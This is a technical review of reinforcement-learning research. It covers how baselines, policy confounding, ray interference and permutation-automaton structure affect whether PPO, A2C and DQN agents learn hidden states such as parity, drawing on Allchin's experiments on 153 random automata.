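Theoretical work has examined how a policy update can get an agent stuck. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied bandits, tasks with a single choice among actions that have different rewards. They found that setting the baseline too low makes the policy settle quickly on whichever action it happened to try first, which they call committal behaviour.

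The mechanism is easy to see with two actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Chung and colleagues mostly analysed natural policy gradient, a variant that, in a bandit, changes the preference for the chosen action by

step size × (r − b) / π(a).

Suppose both actions start with a probability of 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the agent picks the bad action. With a baseline of −1, r − b is 1, so the update reinforces the bad action and the probability of the good one falls to 0.45. The agent is now more likely to pick the bad action again, which reinforces it further. With a baseline of 0.5, r − b is −0.5, and the probability of the good action rises to about 0.52. In runs with the baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of agents got stuck on the bad action, depending on the step size.

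Baselines are usually thought to help by reducing noise in the gradient. To test whether noise was the cause here, Chung and colleagues compared pairs of baselines with the same noise, one above the noise-minimising baseline and the other equally far below it. On a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, while some with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. Every run with the value baseline also found the best action, but slowly.

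They saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lay in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 lay in the furthest room. Lower baselines made the policy lose its randomness sooner and tended to leave it stuck. With the lowest baseline, agents ended up reaching no goal.

Without a baseline, natural policy gradient can settle permanently on an inferior action, even if every reward it sees is accurate. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a value baseline, set to the true expected reward, and a suitable step size, the probability of the best action never shrinks to zero, and the expected shortfall in reward after t updates falls in proportion to 1/t. The noise in the gradient has no upper limit with or without the baseline, so noise reduction can't explain the difference. Mei and colleagues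 attribute it to less aggressive updates, which leave every action with enough probability that the agent keeps trying it.

A2C already has a value baseline, the kind these results favour, so they don't show that it fails on parity because it commits too early. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly, since it assumes exact values and natural policy gradient, whereas A2C uses a learned critic and the ordinary gradient. With the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy in the two-action bandit eventually reaches the good action, but found that a negative baseline could still keep it near the bad one for a long time.

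A2C's baseline could still be wrong early in training. A new critic typically predicts values near zero, and Allchin's rewards are never negative. If half the episodes in a batch succeed, actions have an advantage of about 1 in those episodes and about 0 in the failed ones. The update then reinforces everything the agent did in the successful episodes and discourages nothing, the pattern that leads to commitment. Advantage normalisation would turn the same values into +1 and −1 from the first batch. This might partly explain why PPO did better, although the critic should correct its predictions fairly soon, and nobody has tested the idea on these tasks.

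A2C's reward of 0.66 on parity could come from a policy that committed early to a useless rule or from one that never settled on any rule, because an agent that always plays 0 earns almost exactly what a random one does. Chung and colleagues tracked the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Tracking entropy during A2C training would distinguish the two cases, because it would fall early if the agent had committed to a rule and stay high if the agent had found nothing to learn from.

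## How the source of training data creates or prevents shortcuts

A2C and PPO learn from episodes the current policy just produced. As the policy settles on one way of doing the task, those episodes become more alike, and a fact the agent once needed can become redundant. Suau and colleagues used their Frozen T-Maze to show how this can lead an agent to stop using a hidden state it had learned to use.

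### Policy confounding

The agent sees the green or purple signal only at the start, but it always sees its own location. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal that matches the signal and -1 at the other. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest route.

Once the agent always moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, its row reveals the signal's colour. A network can then earn full reward by going to the green goal from the upper row and the purple goal from the lower row. This works only if the routes for the two colours don't overlap. If ice pushes the agent into the lower row after a green signal, the same rule takes it to the purple goal.

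To define the problem, Suau and colleagues write s for everything the agent has observed so far and Φ(s) for the part of it that the agent's representation keeps. R^π(Φ(s), a) is the reward for action a, given Φ(s), when the agent has followed its policy π. R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) is the reward when someone sets the variables in Φ(s) from outside. The do-operator comes from causal inference, and here it means considering every history compatible with those variables, including histories that the policy never produces. The policy confounds the representation if, for some s and a,

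R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in predictions of the next step:

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

Suppose Φ(s) is only the agent's location, and the agent is at the green goal. Under the trained policy, the reward there is always 1 because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If someone places the agent there instead, the reward is 1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one, so location predicts the reward only while the agent's own policy determines where it goes.

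Suau and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a policy lets the agent manage with fewer variables than the full task requires. An agent can also learn to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If it always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can work out its location from the time, so it can choose every action using only the time.

### PPO and DQN in three grid worlds

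Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on the maze and two other grid worlds, with ten random seeds, and regularly tested the agents on altered versions. The alterations forced the agents into situations that were also possible in the original versions. The networks had no internal memory, so in tasks that need memory they received a stack of recent observations. In this version of Key2Door, unlike the later one described above, the agent can't see whether it has the key.

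| Task | Fact that becomes redundant | Altered version | Does added noise help PPO? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen T-Maze | Colour of the signal | Ice pushes the agent into the other row | Yes |
| Key2Door | Whether the agent has the key | The agent starts near the door without the key | No |
| Diversion | Which row the agent is in | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row | Yes |

PPO's score on the altered versions of Key2Door and Diversion rose and then fell, as it did on the ice. In all three tasks, DQN kept playing optimally on both versions long after it had solved the original. In Diversion the agent can see its row at every step, so policy confounding doesn't require hidden information.

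A second measurement supports the explanation that PPO stopped using the signal. At each location in the maze, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same stack of ten past observations twice, once with the true colour and once with the other colour. They compared the two sets of action probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Before training, the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell. The effect there was weaker at 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell had grown.

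The agent's policy had stopped responding to the colour after the first move. A lack of memory does not explain this, because the colour was still in the network's input. This test measures only what affects the agent's choices, so a state probe might still have found the colour in the activations.

DQN's advantage depended on the size of its replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences it coped with the ice, but with a buffer of 10,000 its score on the ice fell during training. DQN's random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer had discarded everything collected during that period. The exploration settings suggest that training lasted about 100,000 steps, in which case the large buffer never discarded anything. A longer run might have caused the same failure with the large buffer.

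DQN also worked with the small buffer if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO has no such setting, so Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. In the maze, this stopped PPO's score on the ice from falling. A random move can take the agent into the other row, so its location no longer reliably reveals the colour.

The same noise didn't help in Key2Door, probably because it hardly weakens the false correlation. With two possible moves, overriding 20% of actions sends the agent the wrong way about 10% of the time. For the later version of the corridor, *Breaking Habits* calculates that an agent choosing the best action 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door. Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of those visits, because it starts near the key. Adding much more noise might not help either, because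 enough noise can change which policy is best.

### How the advantage weights rare situations

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau proved that the advantage partly counteracts policy confounding. Suppose the critic sees only Φ(s), while the return used in the update comes from what actually happened in the full state s. The advantage is then

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q_rest).

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of the state-action pair (s, a) among all pairs that look the same under Φ. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and Q_rest is the average expected return of the other pairs in the group. The equation follows from the definition of an average. A pair that makes up most of its group has an expected return close to the group's average, so its advantage is small, while a rare pair's expected return can be far from the average.

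The table applies this to the cell next to the door in Key2Door, using a representation that contains only the agent's location. The left half shows an agent that chooses the best action 50% of the time, which here means moving at random, and the right half shows one that chooses it 90% of the time.

| Key and move | Share (50%) | Return (50%) | Advantage (50%) | Share (90%) | Return (90%) | Advantage (90%) |
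| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key, right | 0.416 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Key, left | 0.416 | 0.662 | −0.033 | 0.10 | 0.950 | −0.044 |
| No key, left | 0.084 | 0.038 | −0.657 | under 0.001 | 0.759 | −0.235 |
| No key, right | 0.084 | 0 | −0.695 | under 0.001 | 0 | −0.994 |

For the random agent, moving right with the key has a share of 0.416, and the average return of the other three rows is 0.477. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

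If the update uses raw returns instead, every move to the right with the key has a weight of 1, however common it becomes. A move to the right without the key has a weight of 0, so the network is never directly corrected for it. With advantages, as the policy improves, the weight of moving right with the key falls to 0.006 and the weight of moving right without it reaches −0.994.

Using the advantage doesn't change the average update, as the previous section explained, so it can help only because each batch has a limited number of samples. By the time the mistake has its greatest weight, the agent almost never makes it in training, so the larger benefit is probably that common moves stop causing large updates and the network keeps what it learned earlier.

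Suau tested this by training PPO and REINFORCE agents on either raw returns or advantages in the same three tasks, with ten seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well on both the original and altered versions, while those trained on raw returns did poorly on the altered ones. After 100,000 steps in the maze, PPO agents trained on raw returns responded to the colour only at the start, while those trained on advantages responded to it throughout.

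The agents trained on advantages also kept taking a variety of routes, so their location was a less reliable clue to the colour. This alone could explain why they kept using the signal. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of varied routes from the effect of weighting rare situations. Suau makes no claim about larger tasks, because these three were designed to expose policy confounding.

### Why PPO still formed habits

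PPO normally uses advantages, so its failure in the earlier study needs another explanation. Batch size is unlikely to be the cause, because PPO with advantages failed on the altered tasks in the earlier study but succeeded in the later one with the same batch settings. In both studies, PPO collected 128 steps at a time, split them into minibatches of 32 and made three passes over the data.

Normalisation is a better candidate. The first study used Stable Baselines3, a software library that normalises PPO's advantages by default. In the second study, PPO did well in Key2Door only without normalisation.

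The 90% policy shows how normalisation could do this. Suppose a batch contains 32 visits to the cell next to the door, all with the key, and the agent moves right on 29 and left on 3. The advantages are 0.006 for moving right and −0.044 for moving left, which normalisation turns into about 0.32 and −3.1. Both now push the network strongly towards moving right in this cell, and no example in the batch shows why the key matters.

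If the batch included a visit without the key, that example would still stand out after normalisation. The damage comes from the many batches that contain no such visit, where the updates should have become very small.

The second study also used a learning rate four times as high and a smaller penalty per step, so the Key2Door comparison is better evidence against normalisation than the difference between the two studies.

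### Ray interference

On-policy data can also slow an agent's learning before it has learned the whole task. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a task with two contexts and two actions, where the agent earns 1 if its action matches the context and 0 otherwise. J₁ and J₂ are the agent's probabilities of choosing correctly in each context.

An on-policy agent earns a reward only when it chooses correctly, so the gradient for context 1 is proportional to J₁(1 − J₁). If the agent is right 1% of the time (J₁ = 0.01), it receives almost no useful data about that context. In supervised learning, the correct answer is provided every time, so the corresponding factor is 1 − J₁, which is 100 times larger when J₁ = 0.01.

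The contexts also interfere with each other because the network shares a parameter between them that favours one action over the other. With very small training steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and J₂ changes at the same rate with the two swapped. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, the rates are −0.006 and 0.103. The agent gets worse at the first context while it learns the second. When it has mastered the second, it chooses correctly in the first so rarely that learning there is very slow, and total reward stays nearly flat for a long time.

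Schaul and colleagues called this combination ray interference. In their simulations, which started from low performance, a fifth of on-policy runs passed through a very flat plateau. With eight contexts, agents typically learned a few first, then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

The problem disappeared if the agent learned from uniformly random actions, or if each context had its own network. Making even 10% of the actions random helped, because the agent then got some useful data about a context it nearly always got wrong. Learning from random actions is a form of off-policy learning, which has a reputation for being unstable, and Schaul and colleagues write that its benefit here surprised some of them.

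"Ray Interference: a Source of Plateaus in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that ray interference causes some of the plateaus in Atari games, but it does not show this, and it notes that many complex tasks have no visible plateaus. Ray interference also seems a poor explanation for A2C's failure on parity. Random play succeeds half the time, so rewards are not rare, and A2C never learned a first part of the task that could have held back the rest.

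### Evidence on off-policy learning from other tasks

DQN's success in the grid worlds doesn't mean that off-policy agents generally learn more robust policies. On Procgen, a set of video games that tests agents on levels they haven't seen, off-policy methods that choose actions from estimated returns, as DQN does, have lagged behind PPO and its descendants.

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue that poor exploration is an important reason agents generalise poorly. They demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid where the goal stayed the same, but the agent always started in one corner during training and in another during testing. They used Q-learning, the off-policy method on which DQN is based, and stored a separate value for each cell and action in a table, so a neural network could not be the cause of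 the failure.

One version explored by occasionally taking a random action. The other chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in cell s, and c sets the strength of exploration. The second term favours actions that the agent has rarely tried. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the first did badly on average and varied widely across 100 runs, while the second reliably found the best route.

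The first agent failed because it had learned too little about cells away from its usual route, not because it had stopped using something it had learned. This limitation also applies to replay buffers, which can only store what the agent has experienced.

Jiang and colleagues then built EDE, a value-based agent that trains several estimates of the return and explores where they disagree. On Procgen, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based method. On Crafter, a survival game with a new world in each episode, adding only EDE's exploration to the value-based agent Rainbow raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. PPO scored 4.6%, so exploration made a far larger difference here than the choice between Rainbow and PPO. However, these benchmarks test performance across varied levels, not whether an agent continues to use a hidden state.

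Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, provide evidence more directly relevant to hidden-state tasks. They added recurrent networks to TD3 and SAC, two off-policy actor-critic algorithms. With careful design, these agents outperformed specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments with incomplete observations. They also outperformed earlier recurrent versions of PPO and A2C on simulated walking tasks with some information hidden.

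That comparison changed more than the data source. The earlier PPO and A2C code used one recurrent network for the actor and critic and gave it only observations. Ni and colleagues used separate networks and also supplied past actions. They found that sharing a network hindered learning, so the older code's poor scores may have little to do with on-policy data.

The walking tasks are also a weak test of memory. In half of them, an agent can recover the hidden velocities from a few recent observations (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*). The same paper found that recurrent agents with some information hidden from them often outperformed memoryless agents with full information, so the scores reflect more than how well an agent handles missing information.

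Tao and colleagues also showed how much ordinary settings can matter. In a maze task, they ran either 64 or 256 copies of the environment in parallel, with the same total number of steps. Using more copies meant larger batches but fewer updates, and it generally improved performance. When on-policy and off-policy algorithms perform differently, the cause could easily be a setting like this rather than the source of their data.

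Off-policy learning can also fail when an agent has no memory. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) studies a corridor in which many positions look identical and the best policy is always to go right. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, because it assigns one value to all the positions that look alike, although their true values differ.

Eberhard and colleagues changed one rule so that when the agent enters a group of identical-looking positions, it chooses an action and repeats it until the observation changes. Q-learning then quickly found the best policy. They proved that the method works if the best memoryless policy stays the same when the ways of entering each group are rearranged. DQN did not face this problem in the Frozen T-Maze because its stack of past observations included the signal.

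In Allchin's study, "off-policy" refers to data from random play, which Allchin used for some of the state probes and for the supervised capacity test. Allchin did not train an off-policy agent, so the study can't show whether DQN with a recurrent network would learn to track parity.

More varied data may not be enough. In most of Allchin's experiments, the environment chose half the symbols at random, far more randomness than PPO needed in the Frozen T-Maze. On 153 randomly generated automata, the PPO agents visited at least 93% of the states on average. These agents were already seeing varied data, so a replay buffer would mostly have added similar data. But DQN also learns from rewards differently, and only an experiment could show whether that would help.

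## Why some task structures hide the learning signal

PPO's agents visited nearly all the states of the 153 random automata, but they had a perception gap on 106 of the automata. Allchin found that one structural property gives some warning of such a gap, namely whether two different states ever lead to the same next state. This can be checked in the transition table before training starts.

### Automata that never merge states

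The mod_2 task, like parity, has two states. The agent succeeds if the stream forms an even binary number, meaning its last symbol is 0.

| Task | Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | even | even | odd |
| Parity | odd | odd | even |
| mod_2 | last bit is 0 | last bit is 0 | last bit is 1 |
| mod_2 | last bit is 1 | last bit is 0 | last bit is 1 |

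If two streams have different parities and the same symbols follow both, their parities will still differ a thousand steps later. In mod_2, a single new symbol puts both streams in the same state, so earlier symbols no longer matter.

Parity is a permutation automaton, a finite-state machine in which no input symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The counters for odd divisors, such as mod_3 and mod_5, are also permutation automata. A new symbol a takes remainder q to 2q + a, modulo the divisor, and doubling never takes two different remainders to the same one when the divisor is odd. When the divisor is even, it can. For example, 1 and 3 both double to 2 when the divisor is 4.

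An automaton that merges states can still require a long memory. One of Allchin's tasks, which PPO solved, has a latch, a bit that stays set once a symbol has set it. The agent has to remember that one event, however long ago it happened. In parity, the agent has to account for every symbol, and if it misses one, it cannot recover the true state from later symbols.

### The credit bottleneck

Allchin argues that permutation automata leave early actions with almost no learning signal. The argument starts from the score-function gradient used by A2C and PPO. Suppose the agent has observed h and picks symbol a, with s steps still to come, and let Q(h, a) be the chance of success after that choice. On average, this action contributes

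Σ π(a | h) × Q(h, a) × ∇log π(a | h)

to the gradient. Subtracting the same number from every Q(h, a) changes nothing, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't, so only the differences between the action values count. The contribution is therefore at most B times their spread, where the spread is the largest Q(h, a) minus the smallest and B is an upper limit on the size of ∇log π. If every symbol gives the same chance of success, the action contributes nothing.

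Each symbol leads to some state, so the spread depends on how much the chance of success differs between states. At the end of an episode, accepting states have a value of 1 and the others 0. One step earlier, if the last symbol is random, each state's value is the average over the states it can lead to. In parity, both states lead to "even" half the time, so both have a value of 0.5 and no longer differ. In mod_3, remainders 0, 1 and 2 have values of 1, 0 and 0 at the end, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 one step earlier.

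We can track this over many steps by taking the square root of the sum of the values' squared deviations from their average. In mod_3, this measure falls from 0.82 to 0.41 in the step just described. In any permutation automaton, a random symbol multiplies the measure by at most σ, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the transition table. A symbol the agent picks can't increase the measure, because the symbol only reshuffles the values or averages several reshufflings.

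If k of the s later symbols are random, the differences shrink to at most σ^k of their original size. As before, p is the probability that the agent picks a given symbol, so each later symbol is random with probability 1 − p. Averaging over who picks gives

size of the contribution ≤ B × √n × (p + (1 − p)σ)^s,

where n is the number of states and √n is a safe limit on the differences at the end of the episode. With p = 0.5 and ten steps to come, the bound is as follows.

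| Task | States | σ | p + (1 − p)σ | To the tenth power | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0014 × B |
| mod_3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.10 × B |
| mod_5 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.82 × B |

For parity, the tenth power is the chance that the agent picks all ten later symbols. Otherwise, a random symbol makes the early action irrelevant.

The bound is looser for mod_5 than for mod_3, yet PPO learns mod_5 less well, so the bound does not rank tasks by difficulty. A bound of 0.82 × B also rules out very little, because a spread can't exceed 1.

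The exact spread under random play is much smaller and is the same for all the odd counters. A sequence of r random symbols multiplies the remainder by 2^r and adds a whole number from 0 to 2^r − 1, with each number equally likely. The number of these 2^r possibilities that end at remainder 0 differs by at most one between starting points, so the spread is 2^−r. Allchin's calculations agree, with spreads of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 after one, two and three random symbols. After ten, the spread is about 0.001 for both mod_3 and mod_5. Early actions therefore start with equally little signal in both tasks, so something else must make mod_5 harder.

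Some tasks that merge states still preserve the learning signal. In workflow_api, where the agent must go through the stages of a software process and can't undo success or failure, the spread stays at 1 however many random symbols follow. In no_three_zeros, the spread is still about 0.30 after 16 steps.

In both mod_2 and parity, the spread drops to zero after one random symbol. This does no harm in mod_2, because the best policy is to play 0 regardless of the earlier symbols. In parity, the agent needs the earlier symbols to choose the last one, so it has to learn to keep track of them while its early actions get no credit.

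### When later actions react to earlier symbols

The bound assumes that the agent's later actions don't depend on the random symbols in between. This is true of an untrained agent that plays at random, but the bound may not hold for a policy that reacts to those symbols. In parity, it doesn't hold for the copying rule described at the start of this report, which cancels random symbols so that an earlier action can still affect the final count. Allchin therefore presents the bottleneck as an obstacle at the start of learning and doesn't claim that reinforcement learning can never solve these tasks.

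The copying rule needs only one step of memory, but a slight tendency to copy earns almost no more than random play. Suppose the environment and the agent alternate, and the agent copies with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε = 0 is random play. With one pair of turns, the count is even with probability 1/2 + ε/2. With two pairs, it is even if the agent copies both times or neither time, which has probability 1/2 + ε²/2. With m pairs, the gain over random play is ε^m/2. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.05 for one pair, 0.005 for two and 0.000005 for five.

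With two or more pairs, the gradient at ε = 0 is exactly zero. An agent that starts near random play therefore gets little learning signal towards copying except in short episodes, and Allchin's shortest training episodes had four symbols. Chance differences between seeds could determine whether an agent gets past this flat region, which would be consistent with the wide variation in PPO's results on parity.

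### Why parity is hard for gradient methods

In parity, the last action does get a strong signal, but its updates for even and odd counts cancel unless the network already responds differently to the two. The useful part of the update therefore depends on how closely the network's activations correlate with the parity of the input so far. In an untrained network, that correlation is likely to be tiny for long streams.

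Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved this for a simpler network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. They studied the correlation between the parity of n bits and whether a unit is active. For a unit with random weights, the mean squared correlation is below 6 × e^(−n/4), so the typical correlation at 32 bits is at most about 0.045. The correlation and the gradients both shrink exponentially as bits are added. Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent with added random noise then makes almost no progress unless the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

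The network in their proof can compute parity, and the examples contain enough information to learn it, so the obstacle is the training method. A computer can find which bits count towards the parity by solving a set of equations, using roughly as many examples as there are bits. Gradient methods instead average over examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this average reveals essentially nothing unless the quantity being averaged already lines up with the right bits.

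The theorem doesn't transfer directly to Allchin's agents. With ordinary settings it applies to inputs of several hundred bits, far longer than the training episodes, and a GRU reads its input one symbol at a time.

Removing bad local minima wouldn't remove the difficulty either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped network for which parity has no such minima, at least among the smallest-norm solutions. When the network has half-learned parity, some path always lowers the loss. But the order of any such path is at least half the number of bits, so the loss is almost flat where the path begins, much as the gain from copying is almost flat near ε = 0.

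Recurrent networks learn parity easily when they also receive labels for short streams. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained one on the correct answers for all streams of up to ten symbols, and it then solved streams of up to 10,000. The network first gave each training stream its own internal state. As the training error reached zero, the states of streams that would have the same correct answers after any further symbols began to merge, until a finite automaton equivalent to the two-state machine remained. When there were too few examples or the initial weights were too large, the network still fitted its training data but did no better than chance on longer streams.

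Their training data included streams of one and two symbols, for which parity is easy to learn. Allchin's capacity test likewise gave labels from the first symbol on, whereas the reward came only at the end. This difference probably explains much of why the same GRU learned parity easily from labels but unreliably from reward.

Transformers have a further problem with parity, because it changes whenever any single bit changes. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute it. For an input of n bits, the average number of single-bit changes that alter a one-layer transformer's answer grows roughly with √n, while for parity it is always n. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer of realistic design that does compute parity.

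Training may still not find such a solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long enough inputs, arbitrarily small changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity cause a high loss, so solutions occupy only a tiny part of weight space. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) distinguishes failing to fit parity at the training lengths from failing to extend it to longer streams. The transformer in Allchin's capacity test failed on longer streams.

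Allchin saw a similar effect of length in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the correct states. With streams of eight symbols, the models reached 48% to 62% of the achievable accuracy gain over chance on mod_3, mod_5 and mod_7. With 24 symbols, they reached only 13% to 25%, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Each figure comes from a single training run.

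### Larger counters

Allchin trained GRU agents with PPO on counters with divisors from 2 to 11, using five seeds and the same training budget for each. The table also gives approximate random-play baselines and the extra reward agents earned when they were also trained to predict the true state.

| Divisor | Random play | PPO reward | PPO probe gap | Extra reward with state prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
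| 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.72 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.43 |

PPO nearly solves the two smallest counters and does much worse on the largest, though even there it earns twice as much as random play. It does better with a divisor of 9 than with 5 or 7, but the uncertainty ranges for those three overlap, so the data don't establish an order among them.

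With state prediction (last column), reward rises to about the optimum for divisors up to 9 and to 0.89 for 11. Evidently the agents had failed to learn the state, and could act well once they had learned it. The probe gap PPO reaches on its own, as a share of the gap reached with state prediction, falls from 0.99 for mod_3 to 0.31 for mod_11.

The low probe gap on mod_2 is misleading. An agent that plays 0 on all its turns keeps the last bit at 0 about 75% of the time, so even a perfect probe could beat a constant guess of 0 by only about 0.25.

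Parity and mod_2 have the same number of states, random-play baseline and best success rate, but PPO earned a reward of 0.97 on mod_2 and at most 0.80 on parity in the two-by-two experiment. The mod_2 agents had twice as many episodes per update, which helped on mod_3, so the difference in structure may not explain the whole gap.

The number of states predicts difficulty poorly, since PPO solved workflow_api, which has six states. PPO also solved the latch task, so the distance between an event and its consequence is unlikely to explain the difficulty either. A third task, workflow_reconcile, is a permutation automaton that requires a running total to be exactly right at the end, but PPO solved it because the agent could play a symbol that left the state unchanged. Allchin concluded that the hard tasks combine exact accumulation with poor control over the running state.

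### A test on 153 new automata

The designed tasks had shaped this explanation, so Allchin tested it on randomly generated automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols. Allchin made the predictions from the transition tables alone, before any training. For each automaton, Allchin trained a GRU with PPO for 6,000 updates on five seeds, and used the supervised capacity test to check that the network could represent the state.

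An automaton counted as having a perception gap if the probe recovered less than half of the achievable gain over guessing. It counted as having a planning gap if the probe recovered at least half of that gain but the reward was below 85% of the optimum.

| Automata | Tested | Perception gaps | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 83% |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 153 | 106 | 69% |

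Allchin describes permutation structure as a warning signal with a precision of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the automata with this structure have a perception gap. That precision is less impressive given that 69% of the whole sample had a gap. Predicting a gap only for the permutation automata would have been right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for predicting a gap for every automaton.

The difference between 83% and 40% is stronger evidence, and is very unlikely to be due to chance with these sample sizes. But at 40%, an automaton without permutation structure is still far from safe.

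Allchin stratified the sample to include many permutation automata. These are rare among random automata, and the type Allchin expected to be hardest makes up only about 1% of those worth studying. The sampling therefore partly explains both the 69% rate and the finding that permutation automata account for 81% of the perception gaps. If permutation automata made up 2% of a more natural population and the rates in the table held, they would account for only about 4% of the gaps.

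The threshold for a perception gap makes little difference. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 gives 86 gaps and a precision of 0.75, while raising it to 0.7 gives 116 gaps and a precision of 0.87. When Allchin probed the networks on random play instead of the agents' own episodes, the contrast between permutation automata and the others grew slightly, to 90% against 38%. Allchin tried both the GRU and the LSTM, another type of recurrent network, on 33 automata. The GRU had perception gaps on 24 of them, and the LSTM had gaps on 22 of those 24.

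Failing to decode the full state may be harmless, because an agent doesn't need to distinguish states that call for the same actions. Allchin therefore merged states that have the same value and the same best actions however many steps remain. This gave 28 of the 153 automata a simpler set of states to recover, but it didn't change any automaton's classification.

The 20 perception gaps on other automata remain unexplained. The spread of action values mostly persists on these tasks, so the credit bottleneck isn't the cause. Some agents earn a high reward from shortcuts, while others learn poorly. Allchin compared several structural properties, including how quickly random symbols mix the states, and none separated these automata from the rest.

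### Control leverage

Some permutation automata are easy, mod_3 among them, so Allchin also looked for a measure of how hard a task is to steer. Control leverage is

L = (V_opt − V_random) / (V_full − V_random),

where V_opt is the best achievable success rate, V_random is the success rate of random play, and V_full is the best rate if the agent picks every symbol. For parity, L is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. It is 0.54 for mod_3, 0.43 for mod_5 and 0.33 for mod_11.

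Of the 15 designed tasks, the hard ones were exactly those that combined permutation structure with low leverage. A task counted as hard if training the agent to predict the state raised its reward by at least 0.20. But this rule depended on a very narrow margin in a small set of tasks, since every hard task had a leverage of 0.50 or less and the easy permutation automata had leverages of at least 0.52.

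The rule failed on the new automata. Perception gaps appeared on 56 of the 65 permutation automata with low leverage (86%), which the rule classed as hard, and on 30 of the 38 with high leverage (79%), which it classed as easy. These rates are too close for leverage to be of much use. Flagging only the low-leverage permutation automata would have caught 56 of the 106 perception gaps, while flagging all the permutation automata would have caught 86.

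Leverage measures how much an optimal player gains from its turns. An optimal player already knows the state, which may be why leverage predicts so poorly whether a learner will discover the state. Allchin now uses it only as a rough indicator of severity among permutation automata.

### Checksums and process logs

Permutation automata are rare among random machines but occur in practical software. Allchin recovered two checking rules using an algorithm that reconstructs an automaton from labelled examples. One rule tests whether a binary number is divisible by 7, and its recovered machine is the same seven-state counter as mod_7. Its results are therefore identical (a reward of 0.65 and a probe gap of 0.30) and add no independent evidence about training.

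The other rule is the barcode check behind mined_ean, the perception gap described earlier. The check adds the digits, multiplying every second one by 3, and uses the last digit of the total. Its 20 states are the combinations of ten possible last digits and two possible multipliers.

A mistyped digit puts a checksum's automaton in the wrong state. If a later digit merged that state with the correct one, the error would be hidden, so a checksum that catches every single-digit mistake can't allow such mergers. This is a good reason to use a permutation automaton, which never merges states. But the lack of mergers also makes the rule hard to learn from a reward at the end.

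Allchin chose the checksums because they were likely to be hard, so they don't show how common such tasks are. Allchin also recovered automata from seven real process logs, covering purchasing, hospital care, two sets of loan applications, building permits, billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and PPO learned all seven.

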